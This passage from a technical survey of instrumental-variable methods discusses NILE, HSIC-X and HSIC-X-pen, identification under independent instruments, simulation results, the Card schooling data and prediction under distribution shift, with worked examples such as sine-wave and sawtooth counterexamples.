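The proof assumes the interval, the spline functions and the smoothing penalties are fixed in advance, but the algorithm chooses the interval and penalties from the data. The proof also gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to judge how well NILE performs with a few hundred observations.

### Simulations with straight-ended functions

For that we have to rely on simulations. Christiansen and colleagues generated samples of n = 200 from

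X = αZ + hH + ce1

Y = f0(X) + 0.3H + 0.2e2

where Z, H, e1 and e2 are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The squares of α, h and c sum to 1, which keeps the variance of X at 1/3. They held α at about 0.58 and increased h to strengthen the confounding. For each setting they drew 100 random causal functions and fitted NILE with 50 spline functions.

The tests used hard interventions, which set X to any fixed value in [−x, x], for x up to 2. Fixing X removes the confounding, so a predictor's worst-case risk is its largest squared distance from f0 on that interval plus the variance of U, which is about 0.043.

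The chosen λ rose with the confounding. The last two columns of the table give a rough idea of λ's effect. They show the slope error, 0.3h/(1 + λ/3), that minimizing the first two terms of the objective would leave if f0 were a straight line and the sample were unlimited.

| Effect of H on X (h) | Average λ | Slope error of least squares | Slope error at the average λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
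| 0.58 | 2.412 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.82 | 5.136 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

By this calculation, NILE removes well over half of the bias under the strongest confounding. The remaining error is about the same in both confounded settings, probably because the test cannot detect a much smaller error with 200 observations.

Without confounding, NILE's results were indistinguishable from those of a least-squares spline with the same linear extrapolation. As confounding grew, the least-squares spline became more biased and NILE outperformed it. This comparison is the most informative because the two methods extrapolate the same way and differ mainly in their use of Z.

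The other competitor was NPREGIV, a nonparametric instrument method that does not assume the function is linear outside the support. It did slightly better than NILE inside the support and worse under stronger interventions. Its decline outside the support is unsurprising because it was not designed to extrapolate. NILE's advantage there mostly shows the value of knowing the correct extrapolation rule.

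Christiansen and colleagues suggest that smoothing may also help explain why NILE extrapolated better under stronger confounding, because a larger λ increases the curvature penalty as well. They do not claim a theoretical guarantee for this effect.

A second experiment varied the strength of the instrument Z. When Z had no effect on X, NILE coincided with least squares. As the effect grew, NILE clearly outperformed both competitors for interventions outside the training data.

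A third experiment tested only accuracy inside the support, using an established benchmark with one fixed nonlinear function and 40 simulated datasets per setting. NILE had a lower average squared error than four other instrument methods, including one based on neural networks, even when it used only half the data. But NPREGIV was slightly more accurate inside the support in the first experiment, so no method is clearly best for that task.

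### How much the design helps NILE

The true functions in the first two experiments are linear outside the middle 90% of the distribution of X. In a sample of 200, about ten observations in each tail therefore fall where the function is linear, and NILE can learn the slope from them. A real dose-response curve might start to bend only beyond the largest recorded dose, and that bend would not be visible in the data.

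The interventions are also fairly mild. In the NILE simulation code, the coefficients α, h and c determine the limits of the support, which are about ±1.39 or ±1.73 depending on the setting. Even x = 2 is only about 0.61 or 0.27 beyond these limits, although a sample of 200 usually won't reach them.

Christiansen and colleagues tested curved tails by giving f0 a random curvature between −κ and κ on each side of the middle 90%, with κ up to 4. Performance outside the data worsened as κ increased, but they concluded that linear extrapolation remained beneficial even when the linearity assumption was badly wrong. With a curvature of 4, a tangent that leaves the curve half a unit before the test point misses by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25, about six times the variance of U.

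That test still favors NILE more than it appears to, because upward and downward bends are equally likely, so a straight line is right on average. If a drug's effect levels off at high doses, linear extrapolation will be wrong in the same direction every time. Someone who doubts the linear extrapolation could instead report a range of predictions by applying the extrapolation bounds of Pfister and Bühlmann to an estimate of f0 on the support.

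The restriction to one X and one Z is probably the bigger obstacle in practice. Christiansen and colleagues describe an extension that multiplies the spline functions of different variables, but say that it takes a lot of computation even with few variables. With 50 spline functions per covariate, two covariates would need 2,500 coefficients, and identifying them through the moment restriction would require at least 2,500 linearly independent functions of the instruments.

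## Independent instruments: identifying a nonlinear effect from more than averages

Two hospitals give NILE only two equations, but the independence restriction gets more out of the same instrument. If the residual R = Y − f(X) is independent of Z, then

E[C(Z)D(R)] = E[C(Z)] E[D(R)]

for all functions C and D for which these averages exist. The moment restriction uses only D(R) = R. With D(R) = R² we can also compare the residual's variance across values of Z, and with D(R) = R³ its skewness. Skewness is what rules out the misleading cubic curve from the earlier two-hospital example: the average of R³ is about −0.67 where Z = 1 and 0.67 where Z = −1.

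### Why the usual argument for an instrument supports independence

People who use an instrument rarely have a reason to think that U is uncorrelated with Z but still depends on it. They usually make a causal argument, for example that the hospital set its prescribing policy for reasons unrelated to how ill its patients are, and that the policy affects lactate only through the dose. If that is true, Z is independent of everything that goes into U. Dunker, Florens and colleagues (2013), in *Iterative Estimation of Solutions to Noisy Nonlinear Operator Equations*, point out that economists typically defend the weaker assumption, that U averages zero at every value of Z, by arguing for full independence. Researchers who make that argument may as well use full independence in estimation.

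The argument for independence can be wrong. *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (2025) notes that independence is easy to justify in experiments but often unverifiable in observational studies, where it rests on knowledge of the context. The paper therefore examines how far independence can fail before a conclusion, such as the sign of an effect, no longer holds.

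The independence restriction can also fail when the instrument is perfect. Such an instrument Z is independent of the hidden causes of Y, but the residual is independent of Z only if those causes enter as an added error. Suppose that X = Z + V, where V has variance 1, and that the drug's effect varies between patients, so that Y = (1 + B)X + U, where B has mean zero and is independent of Z, U and V. The residual from the average effect is then BX + U. Its mean is zero at every value of Z, so the moment restriction holds. But its variance when Z = z is Var(B)(z² + 1) + Var(U), which depends on z, so the independence restriction fails. Assuming independence is therefore riskier than assuming only the moment restriction when effects vary between patients.

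### The identification condition

Saengkyongam and colleagues keep the additive error but let X be any function of Z, H and noise. The instrument can then change the spread of X, or its relation to H, as well as its level. Write δ = f0 − f for the error of a candidate function f. The residual of f is U + δ(X), and the independence restriction identifies f0 exactly when

U + δ(X) is independent of Z only if δ = 0

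for every δ that the chosen class of functions allows. (Adding a constant never affects independence, so the mean of U has to fix the intercept.) The moment restriction has a similar condition: δ(X) is uncorrelated with the chosen functions of Z only if δ = 0.

Independence identifies f0 whenever the moment restriction does. If a wrong function satisfies the independence restriction, its residual U + δ(X) is uncorrelated with every function of Z. U is also uncorrelated with every function of Z, so the difference, δ(X), must be too. The wrong function therefore also satisfies the moment restriction, which means that the moment restriction does not identify f0 either.

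The independence condition has a drawback, which is that it involves the unobserved U. The moment condition concerns only X and Z, so we can check it with data. No such check is possible for independence, as another example from the paper shows. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let H, e1 and e2 be independent standard normal variables, and let

X = 2ZH + e1

Y = X − H + e2

The instrument affects X, whose variance is 1 when Z = 0 and 5 when Z = 1. But Y equals (2Z − 1)H + e1 + e2, and since H and −H have the same distribution, Y is independent of Z. A slope of 0 therefore satisfies the independence condition, as does the causal slope of 1.

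### An instrument that changes only the spread

The simplest case where independence succeeds and moments fail is

X = ZH + e1

Y = X + H + e2

with Z, H, e1 and e2 all independent and standard normal. The average of X is zero whatever the value of Z, so X is uncorrelated with every function of Z. Every slope therefore satisfies the moment restriction, and two-stage least squares has nothing to work with.

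Now take a slope of 1 − t. Its residual is

H + e2 + tX = (1 + tZ)H + te1 + e2

and the residual's variance given Z = z is

(1 + tz)² + t² + 1 = t²(z² + 1) + 2tz + 2

If t = 0, this variance does not depend on z, but for any other t it does. With t = 0.5, for example, the variance is 1.5 at z = −1, 2.25 at z = 0 and 3.5 at z = 1. Independence therefore identifies the causal slope.

In this example least squares also gives the causal slope, because H raises X when Z is positive and lowers it when Z is negative, and the two effects cancel. If Z instead has mean 1 and variance 1, the least-squares slope is 4/3. The variance formula stays the same, so independence, but not moments, still identifies the slope.

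Z can identify the effect even if it doesn't change the distribution of X. Saengkyongam and colleagues also consider X = (2Z − 1)H + e1, again with Z equal to 0 or 1 and Y = X + H + e2. One hospital gives sicker patients higher doses and the other gives them lower doses, but the overall distribution of doses is the same in both. The residual variance is 2t² + 2t + 2 in the first hospital and 2t² − 2t + 2 in the second, so again only t = 0 passes.

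That result holds for straight lines but not for curves. We can add x², or any other function symmetric around zero, to f0 without the instrument detecting the change, because (X, U) in one hospital has the same distribution as (−X, U) in the other. Dunker and colleagues study the case where X and U are jointly normal and their correlation depends on a two-valued instrument. They show that the instrument can detect small errors of every shape if the two correlations differ in absolute value. Here the correlations are 0.5 and −0.5, so this condition fails.

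### What two hospitals can determine

Return to the additive model X = Z + V, with Z equal to 0 or 1, and let U and V be jointly normal with mean zero. Suppose first that the error is quadratic, δ(x) = ax² + bx. The residuals in the two hospitals are

Z = 0: U + aV² + bV

Z = 1: U + aV² + (2a + b)V + a + b

Equal means require b = −a. The variance in the second hospital then exceeds the variance in the first by 4a Cov(U, V), because V² is uncorrelated with both U and V. If there is confounding, Cov(U, V) is not zero, so equal variances require a = 0.

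Now suppose that δ also has a cubic term. The most extreme residuals on one side then come from patients with very large X, who are more common where Z = 1, so the tails of the two residual distributions differ whatever the lower-order terms are. Two hospitals are therefore enough to identify a cubic f0 with three unknown coefficients, although the moment restriction gives only two equations. Saengkyongam and colleagues also use a cubic with a two-valued instrument as an example.

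This argument needs confounding. If U is independent of V, the error x² − x leaves the residual with the same distribution in both hospitals, so the independence condition cannot rule it out. Least squares would be correct in that case, but the analyst doesn't know whether U and V are independent. Weak confounding is probably the difficult case in practice, because the difference in variance is then small and takes a lot of data to detect.

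The idea comes from econometrics, where Chesher (2003) and Imbens and Newey (2009) used independence to identify more than averages can. Imbens and Newey needed a continuous instrument with large support. Torgovitsky (2015), in *Identification of Nonseparable Models Using Instruments With Small Support*, showed that even a binary instrument can be enough if X and Y each increase strictly with a single unobserved variable. D'Haultfœuille and Février (2015) reached a similar result in *Identification of Nonseparable Triangular Models With Discrete Instruments*. Neither result requires an additive error.

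Loh (2019), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Independent, Discrete Instruments*, bounds the number of remaining candidate functions. Suppose X takes K values, Z takes two, and no group of X values except the full set has the same probability under both values of Z. Then at most K! functions (six for K = 3) make the first K moments of the residual match across the two values of Z. Matching one more moment usually singles out f0, but not always. Loh also proves that when K is at least 3 and every value of X is possible under both values of Z, there are always distributions of Y for which two different functions have residuals fully independent of Z.

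These counts depend on whether the errors are additive. *Identification of treatment effects under limited exogenous variation* (2025) studies models in which the coefficients on known functions of the treatment can vary with a control variable. If those functions vary enough, a discrete instrument must take at least as many values as there are coefficients to identify the average effects.

### A wave that the instrument cannot detect

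For a continuous X, Loh shows that the identifying condition holds for most joint distributions, in a topological sense. The exceptions include the additive model that much of this field takes as its starting point.

Let X = Z + V with Z equal to 0 or 1, and add a sine wave to the causal function:

f(x) = f0(x) + c·sin(2πx)

The wave repeats every unit, so moving from one hospital to the other has no effect on it: sin(2π(Z + V)) = sin(2πV). The residual of f is therefore

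Y − f(X) = U − c·sin(2πV)

which involves only U and V and is independent of Z. This is true for every f0, every c and every joint distribution of U and V. More patients don't help, and f0 is not identified.

A third hospital may not help either. If Z takes the values 0, 0.4 and 1, the shifts between hospitals leave the faster wave sin(10πx) unchanged, so independence still cannot rule it out. If Z varies continuously, independence rules out every nonconstant periodic function. No nonconstant polynomial is periodic, which is why Saengkyongam and colleagues could identify a cubic from an instrument that only shifts X.

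The other way out is an instrument that does more than shift X. Dunker and colleagues assume that a patient's rank among the doses at their hospital has the same relation to U in both hospitals, and that this relation is strong enough. A small error δ then goes undetected only if it has the same value at equally ranked doses, such as the two medians. For a pure shift this means δ(x + 1) = δ(x), which periodic functions satisfy. Suppose instead that X = V in one hospital and X = 2V in the other, so that the second hospital doubles every deviation from the average. Now δ(2v) = δ(v) for every v, and by repeated halving

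δ(v) = δ(v/2) = δ(v/4) = …

If δ is continuous, these values approach δ(0), so δ is a constant. We can therefore learn far more about a curve from two hospitals that differ in how widely they vary the dose than from two that differ only in the average dose.

### How HSIC-X works

Choosing a list of functions C and D by hand is difficult, and Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest this is one reason few people have used independence in practice. Their estimator, HSIC-X, avoids the choice by minimizing the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero exactly when two variables are independent.

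For n patients with residuals r1, …, rn, define two n × n matrices. The entry of K for patients i and j measures how similar their residuals are:

Kij = exp(−(ri − rj)²/(2σ²))

The entry of L measures how similar their instruments are. For a discrete instrument, it is 1 if the two patients have the same value of Z and 0 otherwise. The loss is

tr(KCLC)

where C is the centring matrix, with entries 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. (The usual way of writing this is tr(KHLH), but H is the hidden confounder here.) The loss is large when patients with similar instruments tend to have similar residuals. Take two patients in each of two hospitals, with σ = 1. If the residuals are 0 and 0 in one hospital and 10 and 10 in the other, the loss is 4. If each hospital has one residual of 0 and one of 10, the loss is 0.

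The algorithm works with any function that gradient descent can fit, including a neural network:

1. Start from the least-squares fit.
2. Compute the residuals and set σ from the median distance between them.
3. Take a number of gradient steps that reduce the loss, each on a random batch of patients. Then recompute σ and repeat until the fit settles.
4. Test whether the residuals are independent of Z. If the test rejects independence, restart from random parameters, up to a fixed number of times.
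5. Correct the intercept by adding the average residual to the fitted function. (The formula in the paper subtracts it, which must be a sign error.)

The restarts are necessary because the loss can have several local minima. If every attempt fails the test, the algorithm still returns its last fit, so users should check the final p-value. A variant, HSIC-X-pen, adds the prediction error to the loss, mainly for use under distribution shift.

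Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that the largest gap between f0 and the function with the smallest HSIC loss goes to zero as the sample grows. The proof assumes that f0 is identified and is a weighted sum of known, bounded functions, with weights in a closed and bounded set. It also assumes fixed kernels, although the algorithm keeps changing σ. The boundedness condition excludes some ordinary cases, such as a straight line when X is normal. The theorem applies only to the global minimum of the loss, which gradient descent may not find.

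### Simulations with effects on the mean and the variance

The main simulations use 1,000 observations from

X = Ze1 + αZ + H

Y = f0(X) − 4H + e2

where H, e1 and e2 are standard normal and Z is either normal or binary. When α = 0 the instrument changes only the variance of X, and as α grows it also changes the mean. The causal function is either the line −2x or a curve made of a quadratic and ten random bumps. The confounding is severe: with a normal Z and α = 0, least squares converges to a slope of −4, twice the causal slope.

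When the methods were given the correct form of f0, HSIC-X had a clearly lower error than two-stage least squares in almost every setting. The gap was largest for the curve with a binary instrument, where moments cannot identify the 12 coefficients and two-stage least squares did worse than ordinary least squares for every α. HSIC-X also did better where moments do identify f0, particularly when α was small. Starting the search at the true parameters hardly improved the results, so local minima were little problem.

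The second comparison used a neural network with 64 hidden units to approximate the curve. HSIC-X had lower errors than DeepIV and DeepGMM, two neural-network methods that rely on the moment restriction, and its error approached that of a regression on unconfounded data as α increased. HSIC-X-pen performed about as well as HSIC-X.

Saengkyongam and colleagues suspect that DeepIV and DeepGMM did worse because they use only moments. This is plausible, but the design favors HSIC-X. The term Ze1 makes the variance of X depend on Z in every setting, and HSIC-X uses this kind of information while the other methods don't. The results also average only ten simulated datasets per setting. In a further experiment with three or five covariates, HSIC-X was clearly more accurate than two-stage least squares when there were fewer instruments than covariates, and about as accurate otherwise.

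### The returns to schooling

The real-data application uses a dataset on 3,010 men that the economist David Card analyzed in 1995. X is years of education, Y is the logarithm of the wage, and Z records whether a man grew up near a four-year college. Men who would earn more anyway may also stay in school longer, so ability and family background are likely confounders. Because growing up near a college is not random either, Saengkyongam and colleagues require independence only after accounting for experience, race, region and similar covariates. Like Card, they assume that the effect of education is linear.

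| Method | Effect of one year of education on log wage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.072 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.142 | 0.050 to 0.273 |
| HSIC-X | 0.160 | 0.097 to 0.208 |

An effect of 0.072 means that a year of education raises wages by about 7.5%, and 0.160 means about 17%. The HSIC-X interval is half as wide as the two-stage least-squares interval, and it excludes the least-squares estimate. On this analysis, confounding noticeably biases least squares. The two-stage least-squares interval is too wide to support that conclusion.

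I would be cautious about the narrow interval, though.

The confidence interval consists of the slopes at which a test does not reject independence between the residual and the instrument. If the model is wrong and no slope makes the residual fully independent, the test starts to reject all of them and the interval shrinks. A narrow interval can therefore mean either a precise estimate or a wrong model. The model could easily be wrong here, because an extra year of school probably raises some people's wages more than others', and the independence restriction is sensitive to such differences.

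Centorrino, Fève and Florens (2019) provide a more direct check on real data, with a different estimator, in *Nonparametric Instrumental Regressions with (Potentially Discrete) Instruments Independent of the Error Term*. They estimate how household spending on food varies with total spending, where a continuous instrument is available and moments probably suffice. They then reduce the instrument to a few categories and rely on independence. The estimated curves remained consistent with existing evidence under several choices of categories.

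### How HSIC-X did in later tests

*Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the HSIC-X paper, contains the most thorough re-test. The paper's own method, DIV, trains neural networks to reproduce the whole distribution of X and Y at each value of Z, using a shared noise term to represent the hidden confounder. DIV does not require the error to be additive.

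Two of their designs show how much HSIC-X depends on the error being additive. In both, a parameter α controls how strongly Z shifts the mean of X. The first design adds the error to f0(X), while the second puts the error and X together inside a nonlinear function. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated average effect.

| Error | α | HSIC-X | DIV | DeepGMM | DeepIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
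| Additive | 0 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.207 | 0.236 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.076 |
| Additive | 5 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.179 |
| Not additive | 0 | 2.693 | 0.002 | 1.158 | 0.675 |
| Not additive | 1 | 0.333 | 0.002 | 0.274 | 0.305 |
| Not additive | 5 | 0.344 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.102 |

With an additive error, HSIC-X was slightly more accurate than DIV at every α, and far more accurate than the two moment-based methods when Z had no effect on the mean. When the error was not additive, HSIC-X was the least accurate of the four methods, even with a stronger instrument. In this second design, the independence test rejected the HSIC-X residuals throughout training, so a user could have detected the problem.

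Holovchak and colleagues also tried a single binary instrument with two covariates and a linear outcome. They prove that the two coefficients are identified if the instrument does more than shift each covariate's distribution, the same requirement that the sine wave suggests. HSIC-X's error in estimating the coefficients fell from 1.243 at 100 observations to 0.116 at 10,000, while DIV's fell from 0.311 to 0.037.

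In another of their simulations, a binary Z only shifted X, and the true function was 3 sin(2x) + 2x. Independence alone cannot identify an unrestricted function in that setting, but HSIC-X and DIV both followed the curve closely. This is probably because the errors that independence cannot detect there repeat every unit of x, faster than the true wave, and neural networks tend to fit slowly varying curves first.

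Their last comparison uses measurements of ten genes in single cells, where the instrument records which gene, if any, the experimenters perturbed. The methods predicted one gene from the other nine in 50 new environments, chosen because they differed most from the training data. The median error was 0.270 for HSIC-X, 0.245 for DIV and 0.247 for DeepGMM. In the worst environment, the errors were 0.754, 0.697 and 0.530, respectively. Nobody knows the true causal function f0 for these genes, so the comparison measures prediction under shift and only indirectly measures how well each method recovered f0.

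## Prediction with independent instruments when the causal function is not identified

The gene comparison measured prediction under shift, and f0 is not always the best predictor under shift. It also often cannot be recovered, because with many covariates even the independence restriction may fail to identify it. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore also look for the function that predicts best on the training data among all functions whose residual is independent of Z.

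In the earlier two-covariate example (X1 = Z + V1, X2 = V2 and Y = X1 + X2 + V1 + V2), the predictor X1 + 2·X2 had half the risk of f0. Both predictors have the form X1 + X2 + h(X2) for some function h. Every predictor of this form satisfies the independence restriction, because its residual, V1 + V2 − h(V2), does not involve Z.

PULSE applies the same idea to linear predictors, but uses zero correlation instead of independence. Jakobsen and Peters contrast it with methods that choose a subset of the covariates and fit least squares on it. Those methods find no suitable subset in this example, because the least-squares residual depends on Z whichever of X1 and X2 one includes.

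### The HSIC-X-pen objective

HSIC-X-pen adds a prediction term to the HSIC loss from the previous section. It minimizes

tr(KCLC) + λ Σ ℓ(Yi − f(Xi))

where ℓ is a convex loss, such as the square. At λ = 0 this is HSIC-X. If many functions have independent residuals, HSIC-X returns whichever one its search happens to reach, and a small positive λ settles the choice in favor of the best predictor. As λ grows, the fit approaches least squares. (NILE's λ works the other way round, since it multiplies the penalty on dependence.)

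The rule for choosing λ, adapted from PULSE, takes the largest λ at which a test does not reject independence between the residuals and Z. As with NILE, the residuals of the chosen function usually still have some dependence on Z that the test is too weak to detect. The guarantees below apply to the function one would reach with unlimited data and λ close to zero. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove consistency for HSIC-X when f0 is identified, but not for HSIC-X-pen. The rule also works only if at least one function passes the test. There may be none if the error of Y is not additive, as in the design of Holovchak and colleagues where the test rejected HSIC-X throughout training.

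### Why the risk stays constant

Saengkyongam and colleagues show in Theorem 4.1 that if the residual of a function f is independent of Z in training, then the expected loss of f is the same under every intervention on Z that gives zero probability to events that had zero probability in training.

The proof is short. An intervention on Z changes how often each value of Z occurs, but not the distribution of the residual at a given value. Independence means that this distribution is the same at every value, so

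E[ℓ(Y − f(X)) | Z = z] = E[ℓ(Y − f(X))]

for essentially all z that occur in training. Averaging the left side over a new mixture of these values gives the training loss again. Nothing in this argument requires f0 to be linear or identified, or Z to have an additive effect on X.

When the candidate functions each have constant risk, it is also justified to choose among them by training error, because the one with the lowest risk in training has the lowest risk after the shift. Weaker kinds of invariance don't justify this. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) studies subsets of covariates for which the distribution of Y given the subset stays stable. The risk can still change, because it also depends on how often each value of the covariates occurs. In one of the paper's examples, the subset with the lowest training error has a worst-case error of 3/4, while another subset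 achieves 2/3.

The condition on the interventions is restrictive in practice. If Z is a hospital label, Theorem 4.1 covers new mixtures of the training hospitals but not a new hospital. If Z is a policy score with a positive density between 0 and 4, the theorem covers any other density on that interval.

### When no other predictor does better

A function's risk can be constant but still higher than necessary. In the one-covariate example, this was true of the causal slope when the variance of Z had a known limit. Theorem 4.2 gives a condition under which the best function with an independent residual also has the lowest worst-case risk of all functions.

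The covariates consist of XS, which Z affects, and XR, which it does not. An intervention on Z is partially confounding-removing if XS is independent of H given XR under the intervention. For example, XS might be the dose and XR a laboratory value that prescribing policy does not affect. A policy under which staff ignore illness when they set the dose is partially confounding-removing, because the dose then does not indicate how ill a patient is, although the laboratory value still does.

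If the allowed interventions include one of this kind that leaves the support of X unchanged, and all of them meet the condition of Theorem 4.1, then

lowest training risk among functions with independent residuals = lowest worst-case risk among all functions

(The theorem also requires the training distribution to have a density of a suitable kind.) For squared error, the argument has four steps:

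1. Under the partially confounding-removing intervention, the best predictor is the conditional mean of Y, which is f0(X) plus the average of U given X. XS adds no information about H, so this average depends only on XR. Call it φ(XR).
2. The predictor f0(X) + φ(XR) leaves the residual U − φ(XR). Z affects neither U nor XR, so the residual is independent of Z, and by Theorem 4.1 the risk is the same under every allowed intervention.
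3. No predictor has a lower risk under the partially confounding-removing intervention, so none has a lower worst-case risk.
4. If another function had an independent residual and a lower training risk, it would keep that lower risk under the partially confounding-removing intervention. Step 3 rules this out.

Christiansen and colleagues showed that f0 is optimal when an intervention removes all the confounding. If the intervention removes only part of it, the extra term φ(XR) remains. This term is the information about the hidden confounder that stays valid when Z shifts.

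Theorem 4.2 is useful mainly when Z changes how strongly H affects the covariates. It adds little in the additive model X = MZ + V, where changing the distribution of Z changes the doses but not how illness affects them through V. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that with an additive Z, their condition generally means that H does not influence both Y and XS. One of their examples is an exception, with X1 = H, X2 = Z + H and Y = f0(X1, X2) + H + e, where e is independent noise. The independence restriction does not identify f0, but because X1 equals H, the condition holds and f0 + X1 is the best predictor. However, the condition already holds in the training data, so least squares finds the same predictor. The same is true of additive models in general, apart from unusual distributions of Z.

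For new mixtures of the training hospitals, one can also directly minimize the largest risk across those hospitals. No method can have a lower worst-case risk, and Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which HSIC-X-pen can match this approach. HSIC-X-pen has a clearer advantage when Z is continuous, because there are too few patients at each value of Z to estimate a separate risk.

### A simulation in which Z switches the confounding off

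The paper's simulation has two hidden confounders, H1 and H2. Z affects one covariate and leaves the other confounded:

X1 = H1·1(Z ≤ 3.5) + 0.1Z + 2Ze1

X2 = H2 + e2

Y = f0(X1, X2) + H1 + H2

The hidden variables and noise terms are independent and standard normal. Because of the indicator 1(Z ≤ 3.5), H1 affects X1 only when Z is at most 3.5. H2 affects X2 at every value of Z.

Z lies between 0 and 4, and a parameter i controls its distribution. With probability i/4, Z is uniform between i and 4, and otherwise it is uniform between 0 and i. The 3,000 training observations use i = 0.5, which puts seven eighths of them below 0.5. The test distributions raise i in steps to 3.99, where nearly all values of Z are above 3.99. Since Z has a positive density on the whole interval in training, Theorem 4.1 covers all these shifts.

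The causal function leaves the residual H1 + H2, so its risk is always 2. The best function with an independent residual also uses X2 to predict H2. Half of the variance of X2 comes from H2, so the best prediction of H2 is X2/2. The risk of f0 + X2/2 is 1.5 for every distribution of Z.

For the linear case, f0 = X1 + X2, we can also calculate the risks of least squares and anchor regression with unlimited training data. We set anchor regression's penalty parameter to 100, as in the paper.

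| i | Share of Z above 3.5 | Least squares | Anchor regression | f0 | f0 + X2/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (training) | 1.8% | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.2% | 1.53 | 1.48 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 2.25 | 2.04 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 3.32 | 2.89 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3.99 | 99.8% | 4.80 | 4.07 | 2 | 1.5 |

In training, X1 mostly reflects H1, so least squares uses X1 as a proxy for H1 and gives it a coefficient of about 1.23 instead of 1. This improves predictions in training. When Z is close to 4, however, X1 is almost pure noise with a standard deviation of about 8, and the extra 0.23 more than triples the risk.

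Anchor regression does little better because it penalizes only the correlation between the residual and Z. One unit of Z moves the mean of X1 by only 0.1, so even a heavy penalty lowers the coefficient only to 1.20. Z changes the spread of X1 much more. If the coefficient on X1 differs from 1, the variance of the residual depends on Z, and an independence criterion can detect this.

Saengkyongam and colleagues ran the simulation with finite samples, for a linear f0 and for a nonlinear one made of ten random bumps. They fitted each with the correct form of the function and with a neural network. HSIC-X-pen and the causal function were far more robust to the shifts than least squares and anchor regression. The causal function was the most stable of the four, unsurprisingly, since they took it from the simulation instead of estimating it. But they call it conservative because it does not use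 the information in X2 about H2, and they judge that HSIC-X-pen best balanced stability and accuracy. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) similarly describes classical instrument methods as over-conservative for prediction.

According to the authors, the causal function does poorly when the shifts are small. The ideal function f0 + X2/2 would beat the causal function by 1.5 to 2 at every shift, so the fitted HSIC-X-pen predictors probably lost some of their advantage as i grew. Overestimating the coefficient on X1 by only 0.09 is enough to raise the risk at i = 3.99 to 2. Such an error lowers the training risk, and the rule for λ accepts it unless the test detects the dependence. Only about 375 of the 3,000 training observations have Z above 0.5, where the dependence is easiest to detect.

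This design suits HSIC-X-pen well. X1 is unconfounded in the roughly 54 training observations with Z above 3.5. In the linear case, someone who knew this could fit least squares to those observations alone and expect a risk of about 1.6 at the strongest shift. HSIC-X-pen has the advantage of not requiring this knowledge, but Theorem 4.2 applies only if the training data include such an unconfounded region. The later comparisons by Holovchak and colleagues, including the one on gene data, used HSIC-X without the prediction term, so they do not test HSIC-X-pen.

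### Independence in training is not invariance everywhere

Gnecco and colleagues show that a residual can be independent of Z in training and still change its distribution when Z takes a new value. Their example, at its simplest scale, is

X = Z + V

Y = V + e

where Z is 1 or −1, and V and the noise e are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. X has no effect on Y, so the causal function is zero and the error of Y is U = V + e. Its risk is 2/3 for every distribution of Z.

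Now consider a sawtooth function:

- f(x) = x + 1 for x between −2 and 0
- f(x) = x − 1 for x above 0 and up to 2
- f(x) = −1 below −2, and f(x) = 1 above 2

In the hospital with Z = −1, X equals V − 1 and lies on the first tooth, so f(X) = V. In the hospital with Z = 1, X equals V + 1 and lies on the second tooth, so f(X) = V. The residual is e in both hospitals and is independent of Z. The sawtooth's risk is 1/3, half that of the causal function. A method that selects the most predictive function with an independent residual would therefore select the sawtooth.

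Suppose a new hospital has Z = 3. Then X lies between 2 and 4, where the sawtooth equals 1. The residual is V + e − 1, so the risk rises to 2/3 + 1 = 5/3, while the causal function's risk is still 2/3.

Knowing how the function extrapolates does not help. Gnecco and colleagues allow only functions that are constant outside [−2, 2], so the values on the training support determine the function everywhere, and the sawtooth still fails. The failure can occur even when X stays within its training support. At Z = 0, X lies between −1 and 1, well inside the support, but the residual is e − 1 when V is negative and e + 1 when V is positive, so the risk is 4/3.

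The jump at zero is not essential either, because the smooth curve −(2/π)·sin(πx) also has an independent residual. On the training support, both this curve and the sawtooth repeat every two units, which is the distance between the two hospitals, so a pure shift cannot reveal either one. The smooth curve's risk is about 0.46 in training and 1.27 at Z = 0. A flexible neural network can learn such a curve.

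This example is consistent with Theorem 4.1, which does not cover the values 3 and 0 because they have probability zero in training. Saengkyongam and colleagues say that going beyond the training support would take further assumptions about f0 and about how Z acts on X. For new mixtures of the two training hospitals, the sawtooth is the right choice, because its risk of 1/3 comes entirely from unpredictable noise. The example matters to anyone who wants to use the predictor in a new hospital, where it may fail without the independence test having revealed a problem.

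### Weaker conditions fail even on familiar values

Many methods require a weaker condition than independence, and some require only that the residual have mean zero at every value of Z. Gnecco and colleagues illustrate what this mean-zero condition misses by adding a third training hospital with Z = 0. It contributes 1/6 of the patients, and the other two contribute 5/12 each.

At Z = 0 the sawtooth's residual is e − 1 or e + 1 with equal probability, so its mean is zero, as it is in the other two hospitals. The sawtooth therefore meets the requirement. Its training risk is

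(5/6)(1/3) + (1/6)(4/3) = 1/2

which is below the causal function's 2/3, so the sawtooth again looks like the better predictor. But if all the test patients come from the third hospital, its risk is 4/3. The method has seen this hospital in training, and no extrapolation is involved.

The independence restriction rules out the sawtooth here because the residual's variance is 4/3 in the third hospital and 1/3 in the others. Gnecco and colleagues rank the conditions from weakest to strongest. The table applies each one to the sawtooth.

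| Condition on the residual Y − f(X) | Example of a method that uses it | Two training hospitals | Three training hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated with Z | PULSE | Sawtooth passes | Sawtooth passes |
| Mean zero at every training value of Z | Invariant risk minimization | Sawtooth passes | Sawtooth passes |
| Independent of Z in training | HSIC-X-pen | Sawtooth passes | Sawtooth fails |
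| Same distribution under every allowed shift, including new values of Z | Boosted control function | Sawtooth fails | Sawtooth fails |

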